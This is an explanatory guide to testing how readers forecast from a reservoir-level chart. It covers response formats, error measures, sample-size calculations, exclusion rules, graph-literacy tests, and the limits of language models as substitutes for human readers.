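| Typing a number | works on any device | rounding, and mistakes in reading the axis |
| Clicking a position | readers don't have to convert a height into a number | the forecast has to fit on the plot |
| Drawing a continuation | shows the whole path that a reader expects | unsteady hands and the limits of the software |
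| Choosing among options | quick to answer and analyse | the options suggest answers |

Long, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Decoding Operators* that people tend to round the numbers they type. A resident who expects 58% may type 60%, which is exactly the threshold. Typed forecasts also reflect both what people expect and how accurately they read the axis. Asking for the current level as well helps separate the two. If the current level is 70%, someone who types 75% for it and 65% for the forecast has read the axis 5 points too high but expects a fall of 10 points.

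Readers who click on a chart to make a forecast don't have to convert it into a number, although people underestimate noisy exponential growth whether they point or name a number. Clicking is less precise on a small screen. If a plot 400 pixels tall covers 0 to 100%, a fingertip that lands 20 pixels too high raises the forecast by 5 percentage points. The mark that appears after a click also matters, because people seem to shorten the bars they add. Most readers of a published chart never add a bar, so the test is fairer if a small cross marks the click in every version.

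Stein and colleagues asked people to draw how the data would continue because showing them ready-made continuations might have influenced them. They warn that drawing may have encouraged people to think of the data as a line, which would be a problem in a test comparing bars with lines. Their participants used a mouse at a computer, and people reading on a phone might interpret the charts differently. The software also turned backward movements into jumps and made people start and finish in marked zones.

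In 2015 the *New York Times* introduced "You Draw It", a feature in which readers drew their guess before seeing the real figures. *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era* adapted the feature for research. In a trial, 35 people completed 131 drawings of the trend in a scatterplot. A yellow box marked the part they still had to fill in, and they could redraw any part of the line. They practised on two charts first, because the software missed points if they moved too fast. The vertical axis extended 10% beyond the data at each end so people wouldn't aim for the corners of the plot.

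The results agreed with a 1981 experiment in which people laid a transparent sheet with a straight line over printed scatterplots. When the points had little noise, though, many drawings began in the right place, drifted away from the trend and came back towards the end. People may have seen a curve in the points, but drawing with a mouse can also bend a line, because the hand moves in one place and the line appears in another. A slight bend in a drawn forecast is therefore weak evidence that the reader expects the trend to change. *‘You Draw It’* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2020) describes software that can be a starting point for building such a test.

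Multiple-choice questions can hide errors that people would make on their own, or produce new ones. In *Beware of Validation by Eye*, 64 people set the slope of a trend line with a slider, and 46 others judged whether a ready-made line was too steep, too flat or about right. About 20% of the slopes set by the first group were badly wrong, but the second group accepted about 35% of ready-made lines with errors that large. Even at the largest error tested, they accepted overly steep lines more than half the time. If the agency offered three possible continuations, residents might choose one they would never have drawn.

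Stokes, Lin and Bearfield (2025), in *Write, Rank, or Rate*, found a similar problem with what people say they learned from a chart. People who wrote their own conclusions rarely described the overall shape of the data, but others who were given five ready-made conclusions ranked the one about shape highest. Answer options are safest when they cover every possibility, such as "rise", "fall" and "stay the same", and appear in random order.

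### Measuring the answers

Four measures cover most of what a test can find. Two of them, the mean signed error and the spread between readers, are the constant and variable errors that Harvey and Bolger used to compare graphs with tables. In the formulas, Σ means the sum.

| Measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | Σ(forecast − correct value) / number of readers | forecasts that are too high or too low on average |
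| Slope of a reader's continuation | Σ(t − average t)(y − average y) / Σ(t − average t)², where y is the forecast for week t | trend damping or steepening |
| Spread between readers | √[Σ(forecast − average forecast)² / number of readers] | disagreement |
| Scatter around a reader's own curve | √[Σ(y − fitted value)² / number of forecasts by that reader] | added noise |

Suppose two residents give these forecasts:

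| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued trend | 67 | 64 | 61 | 58 |
| Resident A | 68 | 66 | 64 | 62 |
| Resident B | 67 | 69 | 61 | 63 |

If the trend holds, A's and B's errors in week 4 are +4 and +5, so the mean signed error is +4.5. Both continuations have a slope of −2 instead of −3, so A and B damp the trend equally. A's forecasts lie exactly on a straight line, while B's differ from their fitted line by 1, 3, 3 and 1 points, a scatter of √(20/4), or 2.2. If the agency looked only at week 4, it would think B had damped the trend more.

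Fitting a curve instead of a straight line is fairer to someone who expects the trend to level off smoothly, because the bend in their forecasts won't be mistaken for noise. This takes more than four forecasts from each person, since a flexible curve can pass close to any four points. Eight, as in Reimers and Harvey's experiments, works better.

The slope should keep its plus or minus sign. Stein and colleagues compared only how steep people's lines were, so their measure would treat a rise of 2 points a week the same as a fall of 2.

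The agency can compare the share of readers who choose each answer to a question about direction. For a question about the chance of restrictions, it can compare readers' average answer with how often the level fell below 60% in similar periods.

### When the future is unknown

The agency can't calculate the errors in residents' forecasts from this week's chart until four weeks have passed. But it can end the chart at an earlier date and ask residents to forecast levels it already knows. Removing the year from the axis makes it harder for them to remember what happened.

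One earlier date isn't enough, because if a storm filled the reservoir just after it, the version that led to higher forecasts would look better by luck. The agency could use six dates, two each from periods when the level was rising, falling and steady, and report the errors for each type of period separately so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

An artificial series with a known rule also provides a correct answer, but residents can't use what they know about the weather to predict it. The agency could also compare residents' predictions with a statistical forecast, as long as it treats the forecast as an estimate with its own margin of error.

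If the agency has no reference to score the forecasts against, it can still compare the two versions' average forecasts, slopes, spread and scatter, but the comparison won't show which version is better. If it keeps the forecasts and scores them once the outcomes are known, it will have some evidence for the next redesign.

### How many readers to ask

The number of readers depends on the smallest difference that the agency needs to detect. Statisticians usually express it as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the choice between two versions explains 3% of the variance in forecasts, as the type of mark did in Reimers and Harvey's first experiment, then:

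d = 2 × √(0.03 / 0.97) = 0.35

people per version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 128

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which means that if the true difference is 0.35, four out of five tests of this size will detect it. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation brings the number to about 130 people per version, or 260 in total.

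If residents' forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points, a standardised difference of 0.35 is about 2 points. To detect a difference of 1 point, the agency would need about 570 people per version. If only a difference of 4 points would affect anyone's plans, fewer than 40 per version would be enough.

It is better to collect numerical forecasts and work out the direction from them than to ask only for a direction, which loses information. If the agency recorded only whether each forecast was above or below a middle value, it would need about 200 people per version to detect the same difference of 0.35.

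A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. With 130 people per version, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.5 points each way. An agency that can tolerate a difference of 2 points can therefore treat the versions as interchangeable only if the measured difference is at most about half a point.

### Showing both versions to the same person

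If every resident sees both versions, habits such as always forecasting high affect both answers and cancel out in the comparison. The number of people needed is then:

people ≈ 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here r is the correlation between people's forecasts from the two versions. If r is 0.5, about 66 people are enough instead of 260.

People who see both charts may work out what the test is about. A resident who recognises the same data may repeat the first answer to be consistent, which hides the effect of the design. Another may guess that the agency expects a difference and change the second answer to produce one. Reimers and Harvey showed each person only one chart, partly for this reason and partly because earlier charts can influence later forecasts.

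The agency can reduce the problem by using a different period for each version, swapping the periods between people, and showing half of them the bars first. If the order still changes the results, the agency can safely compare only each person's first forecast. With the 33 people per version that leaves, the test can detect only a difference about twice as large.

### Whose answers count

A test should use people who resemble the chart's audience. The "You Draw It" trial recruited participants through social media, including pages about data visualisation. Its researchers argue that experts and other people differ little in perceptual tasks like this. That may be true of drawing a trend, but not of reading an unfamiliar axis. If most residents will see the chart on a phone, most of the test should take place on phones.

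Some people will click at random, so the agency needs rules for excluding answers, and it should write them down before it sees any results. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the rules until the version it prefers came out ahead. The safest rules, such as excluding people who finish impossibly fast, don't depend on the forecast. Excluding people with extreme forecasts is riskier because it can change the size of the effect, as it did in Reimers and Harvey's experiments. An agency that uses such a rule should apply the same limits to both versions and report the results with and without it.

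Even sensible exclusion rules can remove part of the real audience. Stein and colleagues asked people to type the largest number on the horizontal axis, which tests both attention and the ability to read a chart. Leaving out drawings that people weren't confident about also excludes part of the audience, since unsure readers look at published charts too. After all the exclusions, only 30% of the usable answers remained for the analysis of the drawings. If one version of a chart makes more people unsure, excluding them also makes the two groups less comparable.

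The agency will also have to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. If it excludes 20% of participants, as Reimers and Harvey did in their first experiment, it will need to recruit about 163 people per version to keep 130.

### Measuring graph literacy

Experienced readers may understand a chart that others misread. Education is only weakly related to graph literacy, according to Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, so it is a poor substitute for measuring graph literacy directly. One established measure is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 questions about 12 types of chart. Its developers tested it on 191 people, who answered about 65% of the questions correctly. A 12-question version, the mini-VLAT, fits more easily into a chart test.

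These literacy questions cover tasks such as finding a value, comparing two values and recognising a trend, but not extending a trend into the future, so a high score doesn't guarantee good forecasts. They should come after the forecast so that they don't serve as practice.

The score is mainly useful for checking whether the better version also works for people who find charts difficult. To detect a difference of 0.35 between the format effects in the lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves, the agency would need about four times as many people, or just over 1,000. A smaller test can still show whether low scorers had serious trouble with either version.

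### Language models as substitute readers

A language model can answer questions about a chart in seconds, but its answers may tell a publisher little about human readers that experts couldn't already predict. Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, repeated several published rating experiments with GPT-4V and asked five visualisation experts to predict the human results. The model matched three of the five findings that the experts had predicted with high confidence, such as that people rate a line as a worse fit when the points around it are noisier. It matched only one of the other 12 findings.

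The model also failed on an experiment about manipulated axes, where the experts had been confident. It relied on the text labels, and its interpretation contradicted that of human readers. This is a serious weakness for testing format effects, which depend on how people respond to the picture.

Models do not reproduce the differences between readers either. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-4V 24 user profiles with different ages, education and occupations, but its ratings hardly changed. Panda told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the VLAT as someone with low, medium or high graph literacy. When shown the charts as images, it got 75%, 73% and 75% of the questions right, compared with 69% without the instruction. The instructions also made the model worse at matching which questions people found hard, lowering the correlation with human difficulty from 0.44 to between 0.23 and 0.31.

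When the model received a written description of each chart instead of an image, it answered 97% to 98% of the questions correctly. People do far worse, so the model is a poor stand-in for them. Newer models may well read charts more accurately than those in these studies, but a model used to test a chart has to make the same mistakes people make.

How well a model matches people also depends on the question. Stokes and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on all their methods. It matched people most closely when rating how prominent a given conclusion was. Like people, it gave the highest ratings to short-term changes and lower ratings to heatmaps, which show values as colours. But when it wrote its own conclusions, only 63% were accurate, compared with 97% of people's. When ranking chart types, it put line charts first 91% of the time, and its choices varied much less than people's.

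A model may get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) tested models on a survey experiment that did not involve charts. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the sizes varied from model to model. The water agency needs to know the size because a difference of 4 points would matter but half a point wouldn't.

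None of these comparisons involved a model forecasting from a chart, so there is no direct evidence that models can replace people in these tests. Models are more useful for improving the test. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated answers as evidence about a questionnaire that people will answer later. Panda likewise recommends models for early screening and for finding ambiguous questions, but not for the final evaluation. The agency could ask a model whether "the level in four weeks" is clear or whether a label is missing, then fix the problem before paying anyone to take part.

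### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a chart

The agency should set its limits before the test, including the largest error it can tolerate. It can accept the chart if the answer to every question is yes:

1. Did people who resemble the audience see the chart as it will appear, and answer the question that matters?
2. Could nearly all of them state the latest value and the direction of the recent trend?
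3. On past data with known outcomes, was the mean signed error within the limit for rising, falling and steady periods?
4. Did the chart lead to forecasts at least as accurate as those from the best alternative, without much more spread or scatter?
5. Did most readers place the forecast on the correct side of any important threshold?
6. Does the result hold when the analysis includes everyone?
7. Could people with low graph literacy use the chart without serious mistakes?

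If any answer is no, the agency should change the chart and test it again on new people, because the first group has already had practice.
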